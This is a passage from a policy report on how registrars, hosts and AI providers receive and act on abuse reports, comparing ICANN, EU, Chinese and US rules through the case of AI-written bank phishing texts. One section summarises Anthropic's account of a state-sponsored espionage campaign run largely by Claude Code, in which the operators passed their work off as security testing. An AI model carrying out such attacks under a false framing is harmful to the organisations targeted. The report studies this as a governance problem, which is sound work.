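Several proposals would give victims an identifier to look up. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. People dealing with the system could use the identifier to find information such as whom to contact if the system malfunctions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and other colleagues, considers tying an agent's identity to a person or company that would answer for its actions.

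Websites could encourage the use of identifiers by turning away agents that lack them. This might work well for agents that book flights or place orders, because they need the website's cooperation. It wouldn't stop agents that break into systems without permission, or that send text messages, which phones accept from almost anyone. Identifiers therefore seem better suited to honest companies whose agents misbehave. OpenAI is such a company, but its models reached the internet by a route it had not intended, so adding identifiers on the intended route would not have marked their traffic.

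GoDaddy, the largest registrar, has built an Agent Name Service that ties an agent's name to a domain name. The agent's operator proves that it controls the domain and receives a certificate that other software can check. A victim who knew the agent's name could then look up the domain in RDAP and find its registrar, so agents would not need a central list of their own. But the domain system's limits would still apply, since the public record would usually hide who the operator was and suspending the domain would not stop the agent from running.

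Providers can add provenance marks to what a model produces. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed data to a file to show where it came from. Google's SynthID embeds an imperceptible pattern in the content itself, including text. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content as artificial in a machine-readable form, but the mark doesn't have to identify whose model made it. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to name themselves in the mark, but it covers only images, video and audio, not the text that the fraudster sends.

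A text message has no place for attached data, and a sentence or two is usually too short to hold a reliable pattern. Rewording the message weakens the pattern further.

| Scheme | Who keeps the records | Is it compulsory? | Can an abuser avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain record | The registry and the registrar | Yes, under generic endings | Not if the name is to work, though he can give false details |
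| Address record | The regional address registry | Yes, for the holder of the block | He can use someone else's machine or hide behind an intermediary |
| Identifiers for AI systems | Mainly the companies that deploy the systems | No | Yes, unless the service he wants to use insists on one |
| Agent Name Service | GoDaddy, relying on the domain registries | No | Yes, by not registering the agent |
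| Provenance marks | Developers, and C2PA for its list of trusted signers | For some content, in the EU and California | Yes, by removing the mark or using a model that adds none |

A website needs a domain name and an address for ordinary visitors to reach it, so its owner must appear in the domain and address records or rely on someone who does. An AI model can produce text without being registered anywhere. Governments could require every commercial provider to use identifiers, which would help trace careless customers, but a determined fraudster could still run an open-weight model and leave them off.

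### Where to report AI misuse now

Large AI and cloud companies already accept reports from the public. OpenAI has a web form for reporting content, and Anthropic publishes an email address for safety concerns. AWS, Microsoft and Google have abuse forms for their clouds. A useful report to them includes the network address and the time of the activity. The address identifies the cloud provider, whose records show which customer was using it at that time. Reporting an attack from a rented machine is therefore much like reporting a phishing page to its host.

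Reporting a scam message to a model API provider is harder because the bank has to guess which provider to contact. If it contacts OpenAI but the fraudster used an OpenAI model through Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI won't have the traffic, and AWS may not have kept it.

The host of the fake pages may have a better lead. If the fraudster's server also runs the program that requests messages from the model, the server will contain the key that identifies his account. The bank cannot search the server, so the host or the police would have to do so and pass on what they found.

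The bank could also send the message to every large provider and ask each to search its stored output for the same wording. The fraudster probably sends the messages much as the model wrote them, so a search could find a match and identify the account. But providers would have to keep customers' output long enough to search it, and let strangers trigger those searches. NetBeacon Reporter can send a report to the right registrar because a public record names the registrar, whereas a similar service for AI would have to send every report to every provider, and would still miss anyone running an open-weight model.

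## Deciding whether a report proves abuse

Once a report reaches the right company, the company has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. A false complaint can take an honest business offline if the company demands too little evidence. Demanding too much lets the fraud continue while staff ask for more, as happened at Trustname.

### What a registrar needs to see

Under ICANN's February 2024 *Advisory* on complying with section 3.18.1 of the RAA, registrars must make the email address or web form for abuse reports easy to find from their home page, and the form must not require a login. The receipt for each report must identify the registrar, the domain names and the date. A bank that later complains to ICANN can use the receipt to prove that it went to the registrar first.

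Section 3.18.2 requires registrars to act on actionable evidence, which means enough evidence to reasonably determine that someone is using the domain name for DNS abuse. A criminal court would require much stronger proof. The registrar doesn't need to know who the fraudster is, whether anyone has lost money or which country's law the fraudster has broken.

One of ICANN's examples is close to the fraud with forty names. A registrar receives a report of emails or texts, supposedly from a large bank, that ask people to unlock their accounts. The registrar opens the link and finds what looks like the bank's login screen, with no other public website under that name. It sees from its own records that the customer is new and registered the name five days earlier. It suspends the name within two business days of the report. ICANN stresses that these timings are illustrative and that a more dangerous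 case might call for faster action.

The customer's history came from the registrar's records, and the bank could not have supplied it. So a registrar can't reject a report just because it is incomplete. It must investigate, and ICANN expects it to consider relevant information it can reasonably obtain, such as account activity and the page itself. The GNSO notes that the evidence can also come from a registrar's own analysis, so a registrar that discovers a phishing page by itself has the same duty to act.

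If a registrar decides that the evidence is not actionable, it must be able to tell ICANN why. ICANN has begun to separate allegations from actionable cases in its public figures, according to CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement*.

The *Guide to Registrar Abuse Reporting* asks reporters for the age of the domain name, if known, any response from the web host, and, where applicable, whether they would indemnify the registrar for acting. A small business that has just found a copy of its website may not know how to answer the last question. But registrars receive many poor reports, and according to the guide they are unlikely to act on abuse they cannot verify.

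### Why phishing is easy to prove

A fake bank page has to resemble the real one to deceive people, so a registrar's staff can see the resemblance too. If the bank sends a screenshot and the full web address, an employee who has never dealt with the bank can open both pages and compare them instead of taking the bank's word. Companies sometimes send their own staff fake phishing messages as training, but a registrar can usually find out whether a page is part of such an exercise by asking the company.

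A transcript from ICANN (2026) records registrars and others judging lightly altered real cases at ICANN's meeting in Mumbai in March 2026. In one case, five people had reported a copy of a social network's login page within 24 hours. Participants discussed whether to also suspend the customer's other 180 domain names, many of which followed the same pattern. Brandon Eastham, of the hosting company and registrar DreamHost, said he would "nuke it from orbit". Only one participant argued for more caution.

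Participants found fake shops much harder to judge. In another case, websites had copied well-known brands' logos, and customers complained that the sites took their money and never delivered the goods. Michele Neylon, who works for an Irish registrar, said he could not know whether a complainant had paid or what delivery date the shop had promised. He pointed out that a sofa can take 8 to 12 weeks to arrive. He wanted the police to look at such a complaint before he did. Many participants voted that the case was not DNS abuse, although a few thought it was.

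A fraudulent shop may look the same in a screenshot as an honest shop with slow deliveries. The fraud depends on what happens after the customer pays, which neither the registrar nor the reporter can capture in a screenshot.

Some phishing is hard to verify too. A page may be gone by the time the registrar looks. The GNSO proposes that registrars deciding whether to search for related names could rely on good evidence of recent or intermittent abuse, even if it has stopped. For phishing by email, Neylon wanted the message's headers, which record its route. A participant from the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio asked about sites that copy the company's logo, promise discounts and collect people's names and mobile numbers but take no payment. Nobody gave him a firm answer. ICANN defines phishing as tricking people into revealing "sensitive" information, and it isn't obvious that a mobile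 number qualifies.

### The argument over the list

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* forbid it to regulate, outside its stated mission, the content that internet services carry, and make clear that no government has given it regulatory authority. The companies that negotiated the 2024 amendments also insisted on excluding website content.

Although a phishing page is also content, a registrar can recognise one without settling a copyright dispute or judging whether an article is defamatory. The exclusion also protects lawful speech, because a registrar can only disable a whole domain name. Michaela Nakayama Shapiro of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, writing in CircleID's *Looking Ahead*, warns that a dispute over one article could take the entire New York Times website offline.

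Many people who deal with online fraud think the list is too short. ICANN received 36 comments on the draft amendments, most of them broadly supportive, according to its *Amendments to the Base gTLD RA and RAA* (2023). Schulman (2023), writing for the International Trademark Association, supported the amendments but called the definition too narrow and wanted one that could adapt to new technologies. The association's members have a commercial interest in a broader definition, since the list usually doesn't cover shops selling counterfeits. In ICANN's *GAC Discussion on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), a session of the committee that represents governments, a speaker mentioned fraud and piracy as common problems that the contracts don't cover.

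A 2026 study by Interisle, a consulting firm, strengthened the criticism. It found that at least 10% of the domain names registered under generic endings in 2025 had already appeared on security companies' blocklists, and Interisle expected this to reach about 12%. ICANN research suggests that for every three names on a blocklist, two related ones are missing. Including those missing names raised Interisle's estimate to about 20%.

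ICANN staff objected that a blocklisted name is not a confirmed case of DNS abuse, and that analysts should separately count fraud and scams that fall outside the five categories. In *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure*, Campling accepts that these distinctions matter but argues that the number of names criminals may control is still a concern. He notes that a name can be dangerous before its owner has used it.

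That is true, but it is hard to turn into a duty. A registrar can't verify a phishing page that does not yet exist, and it can't work out which names are malicious from an estimate that one in five is. Screening buyers or searching for names related to a proven fraud may help with names held in reserve, but a wider definition of abuse would do little about them.

The strongest argument for a closed list is that ICANN can enforce it. Bertrand de La Chapelle, whose Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network helped develop the list, wrote in CircleID's *DNS Abuse* (2023) that the new duty would give ICANN's compliance staff a firm basis for action. To show a breach, they must prove that a name was used for phishing, that the registrar had evidence of it, and that the registrar failed to act promptly. If the contract covered every illegal use of a domain name, a registrar could reply that the website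 was legal in its own country. ICANN's staff would then have to interpret the consumer, copyright and gambling laws of every country where registrars operate.

Shapiro also warns against reopening the definition just because criminals now use AI. She thinks AI makes phishing attacks larger but does not make them a different kind of abuse. The fraudster's 40 pages are an example. It makes no difference to the registrar whether the fraudster or a model wrote the messages that lead to them.

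Registrars may do more than the list requires. One of the Mumbai cases involved over 10,000 names in a network of fake shops. Volker Greimann, a registrar representative, said that a fake shop alone would not normally be DNS abuse, but that he would take down the whole network if one registrant was behind it. Neylon thought the network might breach his company's terms of service. If another registrar left all 10,000 shops online, ICANN might have no grounds to punish it. People cheated by fake shops therefore depend on whether the criminal's registrar chooses to act. That is a real drawback, but registrars need to be able to tell in advance what the duty covers, because they can lose their business for breaching it.

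### What a host needs to see

The DSA, by contrast, has no closed list. A notice can concern anything illegal under EU law, or under a member state's law that complies with EU law, so it can cover a shop that takes money and sends nothing.

A full notice under Article 16 contains four things:

- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact location, such as a full web address
- the reporter's name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse
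- a statement that the reporter believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete

The host must confirm receipt, consider the notice carefully and objectively, and tell the reporter its decision. A registrar must also confirm receipt, but section 3.18 sets no deadline for telling the reporter the outcome.

A host that ignores a valid notice risks losing its protection from liability. Under Article 6, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that its customers store, but it loses this protection if it knows about the material and fails to remove it or block access quickly. A notice gives the host that knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination".

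This test separates obvious cases from disputed ones, much as the closed list does for registrars. A copy of a bank's login page would almost certainly pass it. A complaint that a newspaper article is defamatory might not, because the host may have to know whether the article is true. The test can cover new kinds of crime without anyone rewriting it, but it is less predictable than a list. Two hosts might reach different conclusions about the same fake shop, and a court might take years to settle the question.

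Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can recognise an organisation as a "trusted flagger" if it has expertise in a type of illegal content, works accurately and is independent of the platforms it reports to. Platforms must deal with its notices first, though they don't have to agree with them. If a flagger sends too many inaccurate notices, the regulator can revoke that status.

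This priority would not help much against the fraudster. Article 22 applies to online platforms, meaning services such as social networks and marketplaces that spread their users' content to the public, and it exempts most small firms. A company that only rents out server space is normally not a platform, so it must accept a trusted flagger's notice but has no legal duty to read it first.

### Whether a chatbot or model API is a host

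The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. A model API instead receives a prompt, runs the model and returns an answer. The provider may keep both the prompt and the answer for a while to detect abuse, but it does so for its own purposes.

Some AI services store things for customers. ChatGPT users, for example, can upload files or create custom assistants and share them. If someone published an assistant designed to collect bank passwords, a victim could send OpenAI a link to it, and OpenAI could examine it much as a host examines a web page. But the fraudster's text messages are on his victims' phones, so the bank has no location on the model provider's service to cite in its notice.

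A model API provider that falls outside the definition may have no duty to accept notices, but it may also lack a host's protection from liability for its customers' illegal activity. *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (Cobbe and Singh, 2021) argued, before the DSA existed, that companies selling access to AI models lacked this protection under EU law. The same may be true under the DSA.

In October 2025, the European Commission's position was that large AI models could fall under the Digital Services Act if they were integrated into a service it had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT itself as a very large online search engine, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function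 had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million.

The law firm Burges Salmon concludes that the Commission looks at what a service does, so a chatbot that can search the web counts as a search engine. But people also use ChatGPT without searching. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine consider the status of the chat function unresolved, and they see a case for including that function in OpenAI's risk assessments as a system related to search.

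Platforms receive legal protection because their users supply the content, whereas a chatbot produces its own answers. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that calling ChatGPT a platform could have let OpenAI treat those answers as somebody else's material. The article also describes a drawback of the search engine label, which is that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The Commission had not published its full decision when the article appeared.

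This does little to help the bank. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to society, including the spread of illegal content. This duty covers the service as a whole and does not require OpenAI to rule on a report about one customer. Only hosts must rule on such reports, and lawyers disagree about whether search engines are hosts. In any case, the fraudster uses a model through an API, not ChatGPT.

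### Evidence that only the provider can see

Suppose someone asks a model to write a convincing text message from a bank about a locked account. A fraudster, a bank preparing a training exercise, and a researcher testing spam filters could all make this request in exactly the same words.

The rest of the account's activity distinguishes them. The fraudster asks for thousands of versions and inserts 40 different links, none of which leads to a real bank. Together, these facts would leave little doubt about his purpose, but only the provider can see them all, and only if it has kept the records.

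Javadi, Cloete and colleagues explored how providers might look for such patterns in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020). For instance, a customer that sends a face recognition service huge numbers of different faces might be watching crowds. They treated such a pattern as a reason to look more closely, since the customer could have an innocent explanation. They also discussed the legal and technical difficulties of monitoring, which are considerable when a provider handles its customers' personal data.

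Deciding whether abuse occurred can depend heavily on the provider, as a case from Anthropic illustrates. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes how the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work, so the company's own systems had handled much of the evidence.

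Anthropic found the campaign through its own monitoring. A victim that noticed an intruder would have had no obvious reason to contact an AI company. The operators had presented their work as legitimate security testing, so a single request might have looked harmless. Anthropic spent ten days working out the scale of the campaign and closed accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

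The case is good evidence that a provider can find serious misuse that no outsider would have reported. It is weaker evidence of how often providers succeed, because Anthropic chose to publish it and nobody outside the company knows how many campaigns it missed. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details needed to check it or look for the same intruders in their own systems. By contrast, when a registrar suspends a phishing domain, the evidence is usually a page that anyone could have opened.

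Cloud compute providers may see even less than model providers. A cloud company knows who pays for each machine, how much computing power it uses and which network addresses it contacts. The company usually doesn't read the data its customers process, and encryption or its own contracts may prevent it from doing so. If the fraudster ran an open-weight model on a rented machine, the company could confirm that the machine was busy on the day he wrote his messages, but that wouldn't prove abuse, because an honest customer's machine might have been just as busy.

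### China's duty to handle complaints

China already requires AI providers to accept complaints from the public and to act against customers who misuse their services. Seven government bodies set out these duties in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued in July 2023 and in effect since 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they count companies that offer a model through an API as providers.

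Article 15 requires a provider to set up a system for complaints and reports, with a convenient way to submit them. The provider must publish its procedure and its time limits for replying, accept and handle complaints promptly, and tell people the result.

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem, for example by further training the model, and report the matter to the authorities. If a provider discovers that a user is using the service for illegal activity, it must act in accordance with the law and its contract with the user, which can mean warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or terminating the service. It must also keep records and report the user.

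Together these articles resemble section 3.18 of the RAA, but without a central register. A bank in Shanghai could complain to a Chinese model provider about the fraudster's messages and would be entitled to a reply. Article 14 applies once the provider "discovers" illegal activity, but the measures don't specify how much evidence counts as a discovery. They have no counterpart to ICANN's definition of actionable evidence or to the DSA's test of what a diligent host would recognise.

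There is also no closed list. Article 4 prohibits, among many other things, content that incites people to subvert state power. A complaint about a political essay could therefore start the same process as a complaint about bank fraud. ARTICLE 19 sees this danger in a broad definition of DNS abuse.

China has required providers to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with a provision on AI took effect in January 2026. Neither of these newer rules settles what a complainant has to prove.

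In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, announced results from the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI. It had taken action against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts, and about 960,000 pieces of content had been removed. These totals combine many kinds of violation, and we can't tell from them how many cases began with a complaint from the public or whether the regulator has ever punished a provider for ignoring one.

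### One fraud report, three companies

Suppose the bank sends the same report to the fraudster's registrar, host and model API provider. The report contains one of the text messages, the link, and a screenshot of the fake login page.

| Company | What the report proves to it | What it can check in its own records | When it has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | That someone is using the name for phishing | When the customer joined and registered the name | When it can reasonably determine that this is DNS abuse |
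| Host in the EU | That a page on its server imitates the bank | The customer's account and, if its contract and the law allow, the files on the server | When the illegality is clear without detailed legal examination, or it risks liability |
| Model API provider | That somebody sent a fraudulent message | Prompts and answers, if it has kept them | When its own policy requires it, or in China when it discovers illegal activity |

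The registrar has the easiest decision. An employee opens the link, sees the imitation, notices that the customer is new and suspends the name.

The host can reach the same conclusion from the same page. It needs a few formalities from the bank, such as a contact name and a statement of good faith, but the bank can add these in a minute. If the host can examine the server, it may also find passwords that victims entered, which would remove any remaining doubt.

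The screenshot proves to the model provider that there was a fraud, but not that its model was involved. If the provider searched its stored output and found nothing, the result would be inconclusive, because the fraudster might have used another company's model or edited the wording. If it found the message, it could look at the rest of the account and would then have better evidence of the fraudster's intentions than the registrar, which had seen only one page.

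If the report were about a fake shop instead, the registrar could decline to act because a fake shop is not normally DNS abuse. The host would have to consider the notice but might not be able to tell whether the shop was fraudulent. The model provider would find a request for product descriptions, and an honest shop might make the same request.

A provider could adopt ICANN's standard of evidence without any central register. It could publish a short list of prohibited uses, investigate incomplete reports and act once its records let it reasonably determine that a violation had occurred. But if it replied that it had found no violation, the bank could not tell whether the provider had searched thoroughly, or at all. ICANN can demand a registrar's records when it receives a complaint, and someone would need a similar power to inspect a model provider's logs.

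## Stopping reported abuse by suspending names, removing content or closing accounts

Once a registrar has confirmed that one of the fraudster's 40 names leads to a fake bank page, section 3.18.2 of the RAA requires it to take whatever action is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse. In choosing that action, the registrar may weigh the severity of the harm against the damage the action would do to other people. It can act only on the name unless it also hosts the page.

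### Suspending, redirecting or deleting a name

Registrars usually suspend the name by adding a status code, clientHold, to its entry in the registry's list. The registry then stops telling resolvers which server holds the name's address, and visitors see an error message. Some resolvers store earlier answers, so a few people may still reach the page for some hours. A registry can do the same itself with a code called serverHold.

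A suspended name still belongs to the customer who registered it, so nobody else can buy it, and the registrar can quickly restore it if the suspension was a mistake. ICANN notes that the registrar may also lock the name against transfer. Without a lock, a fraudster might move the name to another registrar and continue the fraud.

The name can also stay in the list but point to a harmless server. Nosyk and colleagues describe registries that keep servers for this purpose. Visitors can then see a warning instead of an error. Redirection is especially useful against botnets, because the infected computers keep trying to contact the name and the server's operator can see their addresses. But the operator also receives traffic from victims, so it must be trustworthy.

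Deletion removes the name from the list altogether. It is harder to undo, and it eventually lets anyone buy the name again, including the fraudster under a new identity. Suspension until the registration expires is usually better for a name that imitates a bank's.

### Hacked websites

Suppose instead that the fake login page is on a florist's hacked website. Suspending her domain name would stop the phishing but also take down her online shop and email. For compromised domains, ICANN suggests that the registrar notify the registrant, the site's operator or the host, any of whom may be able to remove just the fake page.

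If the florist bought managed hosting, the host maintains the software and can repair it, but with unmanaged hosting she has to do that herself or pay someone else to. The host can still disconnect her unmanaged server if she does nothing. Even after the page is deleted, the attacker can put it back until someone fixes the weakness that let him in.

A registrar can often tell a hacked site from a fraudulent one by its age and its other content. Nosyk and colleagues had to sort 108,000 names from phishing blocklists without inspecting each one by hand. They classed a name as bought for phishing only if it had been registered within the previous 90 days and a registrar or registry had disabled it within a month of the report. About 28,000 names met both conditions. The test deliberately left out doubtful cases, so the other 80,000 were not all hacked. A registrar that relied on age alone would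 also misjudge names that a fraudster bought and left unused for four months.

In ICANN's example of the car dealership with a phishing page on a franchisee's subdomain, the registrar decides that suspension is not appropriate "at this time", which leaves room to suspend the name later, and gives the owner a deadline for removing the page. ICANN doesn't say how long a registrar can let phishing continue on an honest owner's site if the owner never replies.

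### What "promptly" means

ICANN considers it impossible to set one deadline for acting on abuse because cases differ so much. It expects registrars to show "ongoing attentiveness" to reports, in proportion to the harm, and to act as soon as possible after a reasonable attempt to confirm the abuse. If ICANN investigates, the registrar must explain why its response was prompt in the circumstances.

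In ICANN's example of a fake bank page, the registrar takes up to two business days to act, so it may not act on a Friday evening report until Tuesday. Research cited in the DNS Research Federation's *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* puts the average life of a malicious domain at four to six hours. A registrar could therefore follow ICANN's example and still act after most victims had entered their passwords.

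A fixed deadline for stopping abuse would make breaches easier to prove, but the negotiators of the amendments feared that it would hurt owners of hijacked names and slow down urgent cases. A deadline for reviewing a report would avoid most of these problems. The RAA already requires someone to review reports from the police and other authorities in the registrar's own country within 24 hours. Extending this rule to reports from banks and security firms would be expensive because registrars receive so many poor reports, but it would not force registrars to suspend a name before understanding the case.

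### How quickly reported names stop working

The DNS Research Federation's *DNS Abuse Mitigation Report* (2025) attempts to measure how registrars and registries have behaved since the 2024 amendments. From early September 2024 to May 2025, the federation processed an average of 10,000 phishing and malware reports a day from blocklists such as OpenPhish and URLhaus. It excluded spam, link shorteners and services that give away subdomains.

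After a malicious address appeared on a blocklist, the researchers checked at intervals, including one day and seven days, whether the registrar or registry had disabled the address's domain name. The share of names disabled within 24 hours rose from about 13% to 20% over the period, and the share disabled within seven days rose from about 20% to 55%.

The federation's earlier blog post gives slightly different figures. In it, the share of reported names disabled within a day rose from 11% to 21% or 22%, and the share disabled within a week rose from 18% to 48%. Its data stop in March 2025, which probably explains why its final seven-day figure is lower. The federation doesn't explain why the two versions start from different figures for the same September. In both versions, registrars and registries were disabling about one reported name in five within a day and about half within a week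 by spring 2025.

These rates don't measure compliance with ICANN's rules. An address can appear on a blocklist without anyone sending it to the registrar, whose duty begins when it has evidence. The sample also doesn't separate hacked websites from fraudulent ones. If the florist's host removed the phishing page within an hour and her name rightly stayed active, that would count as a failure in the study. A name reported on five days counts five times, which gives extra weight to the names that stay up longest.

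ICANN sets no 24-hour limit for suspending a name, so the blog post's data do not support calling average times above 24 hours non-compliant. The federation's use of 24 hours as a measure of harm is better supported, because most phishing attacks are over by then.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement the amendments caused. The measurements began five months after the new rules took effect, so there is no earlier period for comparison, and according to the blog post it is too early to tell. The .top domain offers a little more evidence, since ICANN took enforcement action against its registry soon after April 2024 and the DNS Research Federation later listed .top among the most improved endings.

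Registries, the companies that keep the central lists of domain names, made 64% of the suspensions that came within a day, and registrars made 36%. If those shares held throughout the period, registrars disabled only 5–7% of reported names within a day. Registrars did not overtake registries until the 90-day mark. Yet the amendments require less of a registry, which can meet its minimum duty by passing the evidence to the registrar. AI has no equivalent of registries, so a copy of the system would lack the companies that took much of the fastest action.

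NetBeacon has published much higher figures, with 80–90% of reported names dealt with each month. It allows 30 days for a response, counts repeated reports of a name in that period as one, and includes action by hosts and others. The two sets of figures are compatible if most malicious names stop being dangerous within a month but few do within a day.

In slides for a June 2026 meeting, the NetBeacon Institute (2026) listed publishing mitigation rates and median times among its next steps. It also explained why these are hard to measure. An error page may mean that the host has closed the account, or only that the site blocks visitors from the researcher's country. If a name's servers change, an outsider may not know who changed them.

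ICANN has started to look for slow registrars and registries without waiting for complaints. Its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) describes reviews of those where abuse is concentrated or handled less promptly. These reviews could catch a large, slow registrar that answers ICANN's notices properly but neglects everyone else's reports. They depend on outsiders being able to measure how long abusive names stay active, and no outsider can measure this for accounts with a model API provider.

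### When a host has to remove something

A host in the EU that ignores a valid notice risks losing its protection under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, but losing that protection does not by itself make the host liable. The bank would still have to show that the host had broken another law, such as a national law on negligence. Article 6 also sets no deadline in hours.

Article 6 applies more easily to cloud companies than to model API providers. If a fraudster stores an open-weight model and a list of phone numbers on a rented machine, the cloud company is storing them at his request. The model is probably legal to possess, but Article 6 also covers knowledge of illegal activity, so a cloud company with proof that he was using the machine for fraud would risk losing its protection from liability if it left the machine on. A model API provider that doesn't count as a host doesn't have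 that protection, so it doesn't face that risk.

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) similarly lets hosts avoid liability for infringing material that their customers store, if they meet certain conditions. They must remove material when a copyright owner sends a valid notice, and they must have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) stresses that these conditions are optional. A company that ignores them gives up a defence but doesn't necessarily infringe copyright.

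A bank can sometimes use this system against phishing, since a fake login page may copy the bank's own images and text. It does little to stop the fraudster's messages, which need not copy anything. An AI company might use the DMCA's protection for files that its customers upload and share, but it would be much harder to argue that an answer the model has just written is material stored for a customer.

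### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

The Take It Down Act, a US law signed in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate photos and videos published without the consent of the person shown, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must also remove any known identical copies within that time. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026 and says penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

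A fixed deadline is easier to justify for removing images reported as published without consent than for suspending phishing domains. Removing one image does not disable anyone's email or online shop, and the person in it can usually say whether they agreed to its publication. A platform may still find it cheaper to remove everything people report than to check whether the reports are true.

Most AI services fall outside the Act's main definition of a platform, which covers services that primarily provide a forum for material from users. A second definition covers services that regularly publish, host or make available intimate images without consent. The FTC (2026) relied on the Act in warning letters to "nudify" sites, which use AI to turn photographs of clothed people into sexual images. In the letters, FTC staff wrote that they have reason to believe the Act covers the sites, but that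 this is not a formal finding.

The FTC complained that these sites gave victims no way to request the removal of images they displayed. A tool that sent an image to the customer without keeping a copy would have nothing to remove. A duty to take removal requests therefore suits a site that displays its model's images better than it suits a provider that sends images through an API.

It is still uncertain which services the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers. The Act excludes broadband and email providers (Pozza and Barlow, *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, 2026), but the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) suggests that it may extend to cloud computing businesses. According to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the law applies to each service separately, and it is unclear how broadly the FTC will read "service". The Act might therefore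 cover an AI company's public gallery of users' images but not its chatbot.

The FTC began enforcement with letters, reminding 15 large companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, of their duties and sending the warnings to 12 nudify companies the day after the deadline. In September the FTC was still inviting victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Letters and a complaint form are a reasonable start for a four-month-old duty, but we can't tell from them how many images platforms removed on time.

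### Serving a customer after repeated reports

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox warned subscribers and suspended some, but terminated only 32 for infringement. In the same period it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement reported to it.

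A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling that had upheld Cox's liability. It held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the company encouraged infringement or that it sold a service with no other substantial use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough.

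All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected to the majority's rule. She thought it made the DMCA's protection pointless, because an internet provider no longer needs a defence against claims based on its knowledge of infringement. She wrote that a provider could now sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who admitted that another provider had cut him off for years of piracy.

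AI companies have already benefited from the ruling. In April 2026 music publishers dropped their contributory infringement claims against Anthropic the day before Anthropic was due to ask the court for judgment in its favour. Anthropic still argued in its filing that the ruling was "fatal" to those claims (Complete Music Update, 2026). In August a federal judge permanently dismissed claims by The New York Times and the Daily News that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by their users, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The newspapers had already agreed to drop the claims against OpenAI.

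Copyright owners can also argue that a company profited directly from infringement it had the right and ability to stop. An appeals court rejected this claim against Cox because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. The argument might be stronger against a model API provider, which usually charges by usage and can refuse individual requests. The owner would still have to connect the profit to the infringement.

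*Cox* is a copyright case and doesn't decide whether a company can keep serving a known bank fraudster. But the Supreme Court has also been reluctant to hold suppliers responsible for other kinds of wrongdoing. Sotomayor discusses two recent cases, one against social media companies over terrorist content and one against gun makers over sales to Mexican cartels. In both, the Court required proof that the company meant to help the wrongdoing succeed.

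Sotomayor argued that a court can sometimes infer this intention from specific knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will certainly shoot a person. Cox could not tell which customer of a coffee shop had downloaded a song. A model API provider that had read the fraudster's requests, found the 40 links and kept taking his money would know far more. A court might treat that provider differently from Cox, but the bank would be unwise to count on that.

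A registrar's position is simpler because its contract doesn't mention intent. Once it has actionable evidence of phishing, it must act, even if it never intended to help. If American lawmakers want AI companies to have the same duty, they will probably have to write it into a statute, since *Cox* leaves courts little room to impose one just because a company received a report.

### Cutting off an AI customer

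A registrar has few options because a name either works or doesn't. AI companies can be more selective.

| Measure | What it stops | Who else may suffer | Closest equivalent in the domain and hosting trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting features or the volume of requests | One kind of use, or mass production of messages | Customers with an honest need for the same thing | None for the registrar |
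| Revoking an access key | All requests made with that key | The customer, until its software has a new key | Removing one page from a hacked site |
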